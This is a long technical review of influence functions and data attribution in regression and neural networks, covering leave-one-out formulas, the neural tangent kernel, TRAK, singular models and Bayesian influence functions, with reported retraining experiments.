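The average leave-one-out error also estimates a population quantity, the expected error on new data, whereas a single removal effect does not. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) shows that this estimate is reliable in high dimensions, which implies that several approximations to it are consistent. An overparameterised model can therefore have a guarantee about the population, but the guarantee covers the average over all examples, not the attribution score of any one of them.

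TRAK, an attribution method for neural networks, is based on the leave-one-out formula, but its designers drop the denominator 1 − h_i in practice (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*).

### Choosing among the solutions

When d > n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well, so the effect of removing an example is defined only given a rule for choosing one weight vector. Ridge regression chooses the one that minimises the penalised loss, and as the penalty λ goes to zero, this becomes the shortest weight vector that fits. Gradient descent on the unpenalised loss also reaches the shortest one if it starts from zero, because every step is a linear combination of the training inputs.

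A different rule can give the same fitted model but different removal effects. In the example with two training inputs, if the rule minimises θ₁² + 3θ₂² + θ₃² instead of the ordinary squared length, the fitted weights are still (1, 1, 0). But deleting the first example now changes them to (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the prediction at (0, 1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.5, whereas under the ordinary rule it stays at 1. Measuring the second feature in different units can have the same result. The training data and the fitted weights therefore do not determine an example's removal effect.

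Semiparametric theory does not help in choosing the rule that selects the weights in the sample. If the population weights θ* are unique, they and their influence function are the same under every rule.

The influence formula's answer of zero is correct if, after an example is deleted, gradient descent continues from the old weights instead of restarting with all weights at zero. The old weights still fit all the remaining examples exactly, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move. Deleting any one example therefore has no effect, and neither does deleting the whole dataset one example at a time.

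## Wide networks approximated by linear models

The exact formulas for ridge regression would carry over to a neural network if its output were a linear function of its weights. It isn't, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ₀) + a(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), where a(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀).

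This is a linear model whose features are the entries of a(x), one for each weight. The features stay fixed during training, so squared error and logistic loss are convex in θ. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the loss of a real network is often flat or negatively curved in some directions. Linearising the network removes the negative curvature but not the flat directions, which overparameterised linear models also have.

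### The neural tangent kernel

The inner product K(x, x′) = a(x)ᵀa(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x.

One example is a network with a single hidden layer of m rectified linear units (ReLUs). Unit r outputs w_rᵀx if this is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds these outputs with random signs and divides by √m. If training changes only the weights w_r, K(x, x′) equals xᵀx′ times the share of units with positive output on both inputs. When m is large, this share varies little between random draws of the starting weights. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, it is close to one third.

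Width also keeps the kernel from changing during training. The network can change its output by 1 if each of the m units moves by only about 1/√m, so in a very wide network few units switch between active and inactive. Training then closely resembles ridge regression on fixed features, also known as kernel regression, which is the approximation behind Yan and colleagues' results on treatment effects. If the starting output is close to zero, the prediction is

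k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

K is now the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, and λ is the penalty on the squared distance from θ₀. The random starting weights no longer appear, so deleting an example has a single well-defined effect on the prediction.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, compared this approximation with actual retraining. They trained the one-layer network described above with squared error and the penalty on distance from θ₀. The two tasks were distinguishing handwritten 7s from 9s and distinguishing cars from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each task had 5,000 training images. Even the narrowest digit network had 7.8 million trainable weights.

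To predict each removal effect, they used the exact leave-one-out formula for kernel regression. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual effects.

| Hidden units | Digits, Pearson | Digits, rank | Photographs, Pearson | Photographs, rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
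| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The agreement is very good and improves with width. However, the published plots show only the 40 most influential images, and the ranking of the thousands of others with tiny effects could be less accurate.

Zhang and Zhang also proved that the prediction error becomes arbitrarily small in a sufficiently wide network. The required width grows like n⁸. With 5,000 images and a penalty of 1, n⁸ is about 4 × 10²⁹, and the theorem's other factors raise the requirement further. The networks in the experiment were more than 20 orders of magnitude narrower, so the theorem doesn't explain why the predictions were so accurate.

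The ordinary attribution score can still fail in this setting, because it omits the leverage correction, as it does in ridge regression. Zhang and Zhang derived a minimum for the resulting error in an infinitely wide network. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, the score misses at least a share

λ_min / (λ_min + λ)

of the removal effect, apart from a small second-order term. If λ equals λ_min, it misses at least half. In experiments with λ between 1/16 and 16, this bound tracked the actual error well. The score was also less accurate for training images unlike most of the others, which tend to have higher leverage.

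The linear model gives a formula for predictions at every moment of training, so it can also describe a network whose training stops early. Zhang and Zhang flipped 40 per cent of the training labels and tracked which images were most influential as training progressed. Correctly labelled images dominated at first, then mislabelled ones did, and later the mislabelled share fell again.

### Networks with attention

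The approximation may not work for other architectures. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use attention to combine information from different parts of an input. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, placed a simplified form of attention in front of a two-layer ReLU network. As width grew, the trained ReLU network alone approached the infinite-width prediction, but with attention added, the distance from it increased on CIFAR-10 and showed no steady decline on handwritten digits.

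Minoza and colleagues calculate that the network with attention would need a width above 10²⁴ for the digits. That figure comes from an upper bound on the approximation error, so a much smaller width might also be enough. Zhang and Zhang's networks did well at widths far below a bound of this kind. The measured distances are better evidence. But the experiment provides little direct evidence about language models, because the simplified attention mixes information between all the training images, whereas a language model's attention works within one text.

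Minoza and colleagues also found that small deliberate changes to the images reversed the sign of high-influence scores 2 to 9 times as often with attention. They computed these scores with a leave-one-out formula, without retraining, so the true effects may have reversed as well.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) linearises the network around its final weights, so a(x) is now the gradient of the trained network's output. This avoids the assumption that the features stay fixed from the start of training, and the weights may have moved a long way from θ₀.

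1. Linearise the network. For a classifier, the output is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. The usual training loss, −log p, is the logistic loss of this output, so the linearised network is a logistic regression with a(x) as its features.
2. Multiply each a(x) by a random matrix. This reduces millions or billions of features to k projected features, b(x). In two of the CIFAR-10 experiments, k was 1,000 and 4,000. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that the inner products between examples stay approximately the same.
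3. Apply a simplified leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. The score for example i at input x is b(x)ᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹b_i(1 − p_i), where the rows of B are the projected features of the training examples. Besides dropping the leverage correction, Park and colleagues don't weight the examples by their curvature, because neither made much difference.
4. Train several networks on random subsets of the data and average over them, because chance differences between runs have nothing to do with the data.
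5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would change sign. Park and colleagues choose the amount that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models.

The projection saves computation and, if the number of projected features k is below the number of examples n, usually makes BᵀB invertible without damping. With 4,000 projected features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average leverage is 8 per cent, which helps explain why the leverage correction made little difference. Without the projection, a linearised network with more weights than examples could fit the data exactly, and the leverages would all approach 1.

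Training on subsets probably also helps with exact fitting. A network that fits its training data gives the correct labels probabilities close to 1, so 1 − p_i is almost zero, as the residuals were in minimum-norm regression. Networks trained without example i have a more realistic error on it. If p_i is 0.999 with the example and 0.8 without it, averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of network raises 1 − p_i from 0.001 to about 0.1. Park and colleagues give a different reason for using subsets: to handle duplicated examples better.

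The TRAK paper measured the LDS by training five networks on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaging the five outputs. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks. Earlier influence-function methods scored much lower, but the square of 0.355 is only 0.13, so most of the variation in rank remained unexplained.

Park and colleagues also compared TRAK with datamodels, which estimate each example's effect by regressing model outputs on which examples were in each of many random training sets. Datamodels can require training tens of thousands of networks. On CIFAR-10, datamodel scores had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with TRAK scores and 0.03 with scores from the ordinary influence formula.

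Another test varied how long the networks trained before TRAK linearised them. With k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.100 after one pass through the data and 0.308 after 25. This suggests that the useful features form during training and that a kernel fixed at the start would have missed them.

### The size of TRAK's errors

Tong and colleagues analysed the errors from linearisation, projection and the leave-one-out formula separately, with the leverage correction included. Their main theorems require fewer parameters than examples, d < n. They also assume that:

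- the labels follow the model for some true weights θ*;
- the loss is strongly convex as a function of the prediction;
- the linearised loss has a unique minimum;
- the curvature of both the linearised loss and the network's own loss is well-conditioned, which means that it differs by at most a constant factor between directions. This must hold throughout the region between the true, fitted and refitted weights.

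The table gives the order of each quantity, ignoring logarithms and very small powers of n. Here ρ is the length of θ*, and ρ² must grow more slowly than n. The target is the network's output on the test example.

| Quantity | Test example identical to example i | Test example independent of the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal effect | ρ²/n | ρ/n |
| Error from linearisation | ρ²/n | ρ/n |
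| Error from the leave-one-out formula | ρ²/n^(3/2) | ρ/n^(3/2) |
| Size of the score after projection | (ρ²/n)(k/d) | (ρ/n)√(k/d) |

The leave-one-out formula adds a negligible error. The error from linearisation can be as large as the removal effect itself, and more data doesn't reduce it relative to the effect. The entries for linearisation are upper bounds, which the proof obtains essentially by adding the sizes of the true and linearised effects. An error of zero would also satisfy these bounds, so the evidence that the error is this large comes from simulations.

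Tong and colleagues simulated logistic regression with three labels, 100 features and 200 weights. When the test and training examples were identical, the middle 90 per cent of the true effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 in size. The linearised effects ranged from 0.18 to 1.09, so they were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as the true effects.

This overestimate comes mainly from linearising TRAK's output, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than from anything specific to neural networks. Logistic regression with three labels already has a convex loss, but this output is not linear in the model's weights. If all three labels are equally likely, linearising the output halves the average curvature of the loss, which doubles the predicted effects. The simulation therefore shows an error that TRAK's formula introduces in a model that didn't need linearising, but it doesn't test whether linearisation works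 for a non-convex loss.

### Rankings and strong influences

Scores with large errors can still be useful. An example's effect on its own prediction is about ρ times as large as its effect on the prediction for an unrelated example, and linearisation preserves this gap. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate strong influences from weak ones even though it doesn't preserve the exact ranking.

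The projection can make an example's score for itself hard to distinguish from its score for an unrelated example. Projecting d dimensions onto k random ones multiplies the first score by k/d and the second by the larger factor √(k/d). The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers inner products between projected features, and the score also contains the inverse matrix (BᵀB)⁻¹. To keep the scores distinguishable, k must be much larger than d/ρ².

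In the simulation, Tong and colleagues compared a weak effect between identical examples (the 5th percentile) with a strong effect between unrelated ones (the 95th percentile). The ratio of the first to the second was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 1.11 when k was half of d, 0.89 when k was a quarter of d, and 0.42 when k was a tenth of d.

Real applications of TRAK reduce the dimension by a much larger factor. If the same scaling held for a network with ten million weights and 4,000 projected features, ρ² would have to be much larger than 2,500. Averaging over M networks with independent projections relaxes the condition, because Mk replaces k. With 100 networks, ρ² would only have to be much larger than 25. TRAK averages 1 − p_i separately from the rest of the score, which leaves a bias that more networks don't remove. Tong and colleagues argue, however,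 that this bias doesn't close the gap.

They also tested rankings on CIFAR-10, using a logistic regression with 1,800 weights that classified 39 per cent of test images correctly. For each of 100 test images, they ranked the same 100 training images by their effect. The table shows how often each method found the training image with the largest positive effect, and what share of the true top 10 and top 50 it recovered. The last row gives the values expected from a random ranking.

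| Method | Top image found | Top 10 recovered | Top 50 recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearised model | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TRAK, k = 1,350 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| TRAK, k = 900 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| TRAK, k = 450 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At k = 450, TRAK still found the top image far more often than chance, but its top 50 was not much better than a random half. Even the linearised model put the top five in the correct order for only 6 of the 100 test images.

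Park and colleagues' deletion experiments also suggest that TRAK is good at finding training examples with a strong influence. They trained a model to match images with captions. For each of 100 test pairs, they used TRAK to choose 400 training pairs, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and retrained the model without them. This lowered the similarity score between the test image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 training pairs most similar to the test pair lowered it by only 0.11.

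Tong and colleagues prove a separation between a training example's effect on itself and its effect on something unrelated. But attribution usually concerns a new input that is somewhat similar to many training examples. They sketch an extension in which a correlation of α between two inputs multiplies the larger effect by α. If ρ is 10, α would have to be well above 0.1 for the example to stand out from unrelated ones.

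### From few parameters to many

Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of the case d > n. They add a ridge penalty, which makes the Hessians invertible, and argue that the projection would shrink the scores in the same way if the other conditions still held. They leave a full theory of overparameterised models for future work.

Tong and colleagues' one example of a neural network is far from that case. It has a single hidden layer and requires n to exceed d and be much larger than the square of the width, whereas the kernel approximation relies on very wide networks. When checking one of the conditions, they also replace the activation function with σ(x) = x for simplicity. The network is then a linear function of its p inputs, and its gradients span at most p dimensions. Since it has more than p weights, the linearised loss has flat directions, which violates the condition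 on curvature. The example therefore doesn't establish that any single nonlinear network meets all the conditions.

Where the theorems apply, they assume much the same things as the theory of logistic regression with few parameters, including that the sample can identify the true weights and that the curvature is invertible. Under these assumptions, the population influence function also exists. The wide networks that Zhang and Zhang studied have no such unique population weights. For these networks, the result is instead a formula for retraining on one dataset.

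### The assumption that remains

Linearising the network makes the loss convex and removes the corners that ReLU units create, but it doesn't make the minimum unique or the curvature matrix invertible when d > n. Zhang and Zhang get uniqueness and invertibility by adding a penalty, TRAK relies on its random projection for them, and Tong and colleagues assume both in their main theorems.

Linearisation works only if the network retrained without example i behaves like the linear model built around the original network. Zhang and Zhang proved that it does for one kind of extremely wide network. There is no such proof for TRAK, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how suitable the linear approximation is. Retraining from random weights can produce different features, while TRAK keeps the features that the network learned with example i in the training set.

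A model with two weights shows what TRAK's linearisation can miss. Let

f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂,

and train it by gradient descent from small, equal, positive weights. The training inputs are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), both with label 1. The weights converge to u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, so the prediction at the test input (0, 1) is 0. If training starts again without B, the two weights stay equal throughout. Both squares reach 0.5, and the prediction at the test input becomes 0.5.

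The model linearised around the original fit predicts no change at the test input. The gradient of the output there is (0, 2u₂), which is zero at the fitted weights, so refitting the linear model can't change the prediction. The linear model has a convex loss and can be refit exactly, but it misses the whole effect because B determined which feature the original model learned to use.

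## Networks whose best weights are not unique

Many settings of a network's weights give the same function because of the network's design, so more data does not remove the problem. This affects both the attribution formula, which needs an inverse Hessian, and efficiency theory, which needs a target with a single value for each distribution. A ridge penalty or a random projection can make a curvature matrix invertible, but many settings of the weights still give the same function.

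### Singular models

Doubling the bias and incoming weights of a hidden ReLU unit doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function. The same holds for any positive factor, so each hidden unit contributes a curve of equivalent weights.

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible. For a network with output f(x; θ) and normal noise of variance 1, this matrix is

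I(θ) = E[∇f(X; θ) ∇f(X; θ)ᵀ].

The matrix I(θ) measures how strongly the output responds to each direction of change in the weights. At weights that give the true function, it equals the Hessian of the expected squared-error loss. Moving along one of the ReLU curves leaves the output unchanged, so ∇f has no component in that direction and I(θ) loses rank. Murfet and colleagues show that I(θ) loses rank at all but trivial settings of a ReLU network's weights.

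Networks of smooth units lack this scaling curve, but they become singular when some units are redundant. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, gives the example of a network with two tanh units whose true function, b₀ tanh(a₀x), needs only one. The second unit can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weight, or both units can have the incoming weight a₀ and any outgoing weights that sum to b₀. For such networks, the weights that give the true function form a continuous set exactly when a smaller network could give the same function.

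This redundancy may be part of why networks learn so well. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare the logistic curve σ(α + βx) with the small network γ + δσ(α + βx). The network is singular because α and β have no effect when δ is zero. They prove that the best-fitting network beats a constant prediction whenever the mean outcome depends on x. Smooth models with unique weights and an invertible information matrix lack this guarantee. For example, if x is normal with mean zero and the probability of a yes depends slightly on how far x is from zero, the best logistic curve is flat. These theorems concern the best fit to a whole population, not the weights that training finds.

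### The normal limit

In a regular model, √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, I(θ*)⁻¹. The efficient influence function of the weights contains the same inverse. When the true weights form a curve, θ* is not unique and the matrix has no inverse. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, and Fukumizu both conclude that the normal limit fails. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, add that the fitted function still converges to the true one.

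In one of their examples, the network is v tanh(wx) and the true function is zero. For any fixed w, fitting v is an ordinary regression on one feature, and v̂ has a normal limit. But training also chooses w, so it selects the feature tanh(wx) that best matches the noise. The fitted function's predictions are therefore not averages of independent terms, even approximately. If two features fit almost equally well, deleting one example can change which is selected, as it did with Víšek's two lines.

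Fukumizu studied how much a network can gain by fitting noise in this way. In a regular model, the log-likelihood of the fitted weights exceeds that of the true ones by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. With one redundant tanh unit, this excess grows without limit, and with two it is at least of order log n, with a probability that does not vanish. The proof uses units with very large weights, which can respond to ever smaller regions of the input. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (Rynkiewicz, 2010) shows that the excess has a limiting distribution if the weights are bounded and the units cannot switch off. These conditions are closer to practice, but the limit is a maximum over many normal variables, so the usual theory still doesn't apply.

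### A network with two weights

The network f(x) = abx is simple enough to work out completely. Let β̂ be the slope from ordinary regression through the origin, r_i = y_i − β̂x_i the residual of example i, and s the mean of x_i². With squared error, the mean loss is

½s(ab − β̂)² + a constant.

Every pair of weights with ab = β̂ is a minimum, and if β̂ isn't zero these pairs form a smooth curve. The gradient of the output is xv, where v = (b, a). On the curve,

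g_i = −r_i x_i v and H = s vvᵀ.

H has rank one because the loss has curvature only in the direction v. The loss is flat in the direction (a, −b), which is tangent to the curve.

The pseudoinverse of H inverts the curvature where there is some and ignores the flat directions. With it, the score for the prediction at a test input x₀ is

−x₀ x_i r_i / (ns).

Both a and b have cancelled, leaving the score from ordinary regression. It is the same everywhere on the curve.

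Damping gives a different answer. A damping constant of λ multiplies the score by

s(a² + b²) / (s(a² + b²) + λ),

which depends on where training stopped. Suppose s = 1, β̂ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. The factor is 0.17 at a = b = 0.1 and 0.91 at a = 1, b = 0.01, although the two networks make identical predictions.

In this network, damping shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the network a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with two uncorrelated features, damping can even change a score's sign. Suppose an example contributes +3 through the first feature and −2 through the second, for a total score of +1. If (a₁, b₁) = (0.1, 0.1) and (a₂, b₂) = (1, 0.01), damping changes the total to 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3.

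### Where the two lines cross

If β̂ = 0, the minima are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0. Gradient descent that starts with a = b keeps the weights equal, so it ends at the origin. There v is zero, so every g_i, the gradient of the prediction and H are zero. The formula therefore predicts that no deletion has any effect, whatever the damping.

Suppose that deleting one example changes the regression slope from 0 to 0.0001. The best prediction changes by 0.0001x₀, as in ordinary regression. The weights must then satisfy ab = 0.0001, and the points nearest to the origin that do so are a = b = 0.01 and a = b = −0.01. Each weight moves by the square root of the change in the slope, which is a hundred times the change itself. The square root has an infinite derivative at zero, so no first-order formula could predict this movement. Elsewhere on the axes, for example at a = 1 and b = 0, the pseudoinverse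 still gives the right answer.

The efficiency theory for the weights fails at the same point. If we choose a = b ≥ 0, then a is the square root of the slope, which is not differentiable at zero. By a 1991 theorem from Van Der Vaart's *On Differentiable Functionals*, cited by Hirano and Porter, a therefore has no regular estimator there. *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues, 2000) studies how estimates converge in such cases. If the true slope is zero, β̂ is of order n^(−1/2), and when β̂ is positive, a is of order n^(−1/4). With a million examples, that is about 0.001 for the slope and 0.03 for the weight. The product ab keeps its ordinary influence function and its normal limit throughout.

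With noisy data and no penalty, β̂ is unlikely to be exactly zero. It is usually of order n^(−1/2), and a deletion changes it by only about 1/n, so the pseudoinverse formula for predictions normally works. Adding a penalty of ½λ(a² + b²) during training sets both weights to exactly zero whenever s|β̂| is at most λ. Well inside that range, the weights stay at zero after a deletion, so the formula is correct to predict no effect. If β̂ exceeds λ/s, the penalised loss has two minima, a = b = ±√(β̂ − λ/s). The minimum is still not unique, but the Hessian is invertible at each one and both give the same predictions. The formula has difficulty because of flat directions, not because of the number of minima.

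### When a prediction has a well-defined influence

The example suggests two conditions under which deleting a training point has a definite first-order effect on a prediction, even if its effect on the weights is arbitrary.

- The gradients of the prediction and of the training losses have no component in the flat directions of H, at θ̂ or at nearby minima.
- H has the same rank at all these minima, so they form a smooth surface.

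Some coordinates then run along the surface and the others run across it. The loss has a unique, curved minimum in the coordinates that run across, so the implicit function theorem applies to them as it did in logistic regression. The coordinates that run along the surface can change without affecting the prediction.

Training gradients meet the first condition automatically if a direction is flat because no training output changes along it. A test prediction may still change, as in overparameterised linear regression when the test input has a component outside the span of the training inputs. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues give conditions under which long training leads to the pseudoinverse formula.)

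The second condition fails at the origin in the two-weight network, where the rank falls from one to zero. It may fail in larger networks too. Murfet and colleagues estimated how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss t approaches zero. If the loss is quadratic in k directions and exactly flat in the others, the volume shrinks like t^(k/2). In a network with five ReLU units and 21 weights, the best weights form a five-dimensional surface, so k should be 16, but they estimated it at only about 1.1. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on random sampling and the theory doesn't strictly cover the corners of ReLU units. But if it is even roughly right, the loss near the minimum is much flatter than a quadratic, and a Hessian describes it poorly.

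The same paper compared two ways of averaging predictions over many plausible weights instead of using the single best fit. Sampling the last two layers' weights reduced prediction error in each of four small architectures. A normal approximation with the inverse Hessian as its covariance did far worse than the single best fit.

### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues apply sampling to attribution in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They replace the single fitted θ̂ with a probability distribution over weights, proportional to

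exp(−Σ w_j ℓ_j(θ)) × prior(θ),

where the multipliers w_j all equal 1 for the full dataset. The quantity of interest is now the average of the target m(θ) over this distribution. Its derivative with respect to w_i is

−Cov(ℓ_i(θ), m(θ)),

and this covariance, with its minus sign, is the Bayesian influence function. The derivation is short. Raising w_i changes the log probability of θ at the rate −ℓ_i(θ) plus the average of ℓ_i, which is the score of a path in the sense of semiparametric theory. The path runs through distributions over weights, though, not through distributions of the data.

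Deleting example i lowers its multiplier from 1 to 0, so the predicted removal effect is +Cov(ℓ_i, m). If m is a test loss and the covariance is positive, weights that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the test example, so the training example was helping. The calculation requires neither a Hessian nor a unique minimum. Statisticians already knew this covariance as the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife, a relative of Jaeckel's method.

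In a regular model with a large sample, the distribution over weights is close to a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹/n. The covariance of the two losses is then

(1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

plus terms of order 1/n². The leading term is the ordinary attribution score, with the same leverage error.

Sampling the full distribution for a large network isn't feasible, and attribution usually concerns one trained network anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a local version, which replaces the prior with

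exp(−½γ‖θ − θ̂‖²).

A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the trained weights. To leading order, the result is the damped attribution score with a damping constant of γ/n.

In the two-weight network at a = b = 0, the local version improves on the damped formula. By symmetry, its estimate of the effect on the prediction at x₀ is −x₀x_i y_i Var(ab), which has the right sign and ranks the examples correctly. The size of the estimate depends on γ, and the table gives it as a share of the ordinary regression score for 10,000 examples with s = 1.

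| γ | Share of the ordinary score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

For a linear regression that fits its data exactly, the local version gives an influence of zero, the same wrong answer that the classical formula gives for the minimum-norm solution. The samples are distributed symmetrically around θ̂, and each training loss is the same at points opposite each other across θ̂, so its covariance with any prediction is zero.

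### Retraining experiments

To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts from the trained weights and repeats the step

θ ← θ − (ε/2)[nβ × (mean gradient over a random batch) + γ(θ − θ̂)] + normal noise of variance ε.

Here ε is the step size, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the data are weighted relative to the noise and the pull towards θ̂. The program records the losses on the training and test examples at each step and computes their covariances at the end.

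The main test used a network with about two million weights and 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. Kreer and colleagues retrained the network on 100 random subsets and compared the losses on 10,000 test images with each method's predictions. They mainly compared their Bayesian method with EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. The two methods scored similarly on the LDS, with the Bayesian method slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on large ones. Both scored higher than a plain inner product of gradients and TRAK (with a single network instead of its usual average). EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method.

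Two details make these scores harder to interpret. The network used to compute the attributions was trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained networks were trained for only one. Also, the paper's LDS formula ranks the test images within each retrained network, whereas the usual LDS ranks the retrained networks for each test image, so differences in difficulty between test images can affect the result.

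The LDS also varied substantially across repeats of the whole experiment with new random seeds, although the Bayesian and EK-FAC scores rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

The results were worse for Pythia-14M, a small language model that was fine-tuned on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The task was to predict its losses on 256 other passages.

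| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

Even with the best sampler settings from a wide search, the Bayesian method scored only half as high as EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues blame immature sampling methods rather than the definition. They may be right, but the tuned method also scored below the plain inner product, so it has not yet been shown to handle flat directions better in language models.

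Its clearest advantage is speed when there are few examples to compare. On the largest Pythia models tested, with 400 training passages and 18 test prompts, it was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC. Retraining those models to check the attributions would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measured only speed.

### What the sampler's settings change

The pull γ and the inverse temperature β determine which distribution the method samples, so the meaning of a score depends on them. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose either. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000, which to leading order is equivalent to the classical formula with a damping constant of γ/(nβ) = 50. In any direction where the mean loss has curvature well below 50, the score is close to a plain inner product of gradients.

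On CIFAR-10, the LDS changed little as nβ varied from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, provided the sampler ran for 100 steps before recording and its losses stabilised. For the language model, the LDS was sensitive to the settings. The usual guarantees that the sampler reaches the intended distribution may not hold in singular models, so a stable score may still be wrong.

The settings might also affect a score's sign. For a test photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method scored training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. Oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general but make lemons harder to tell from other fruit, and the settings might determine which effect a method detects. They did not test this explanation by retraining the network.

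The method also assumes that retraining a network resembles drawing from this distribution. The local samples all come from near one trained network, so the method, like TRAK, can't detect when training without an example would have led to weights far from that network's.

### Extensions

The local version doesn't require θ̂ to be a minimum, so researchers can compute it at any point in training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses it to follow how an example's influence changes as a network develops.

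In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use functional attribution to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. They vary the weights around their trained values and measure how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the network is processing the input unusually. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

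Keenan and colleagues attribute this result to the flat directions. A backdoor must preserve the network's normal behaviour, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the loss on trusted examples hardly changes. An inverse Hessian gives these directions the most weight, and damping affects them most. Their method uses trusted examples rather than the training data, so its success doesn't test whether the scores predict the effects of removing training examples.

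## Small deep networks tested by retraining

Koh and Liang also tried the attribution formula on a small convolutional neural network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, that broke several of the formula's conditions. The network's loss was not convex, and training had not converged after 500,000 steps, since further training lowered the loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the most influence on one test image, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in the test loss was 0.86.

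This is a good result, but two features of the test made it easier to achieve. The network had only 2,616 weights for about 5,500 images, so it was not overparameterised. Koh and Liang also measured the actual effect of each deletion by training the existing network for another 30,000 steps without the image, rather than starting again from the original weights. The test therefore could not show whether training without the image would have reached a different solution.

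### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether this success extends to larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. A network for Iris can be small enough that its Hessian can be inverted exactly, so any error comes from the formula and not from the computation. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared predicted and actual effects for the most influential sixth of the training flowers.

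In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that this sharper curvature makes the linear approximation worse.

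They then tested standard image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives rank correlations for the 40 most influential training images, in networks trained with weight decay. It lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | Digits, highest-loss test image | Digits, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss | CIFAR-10, median-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
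| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
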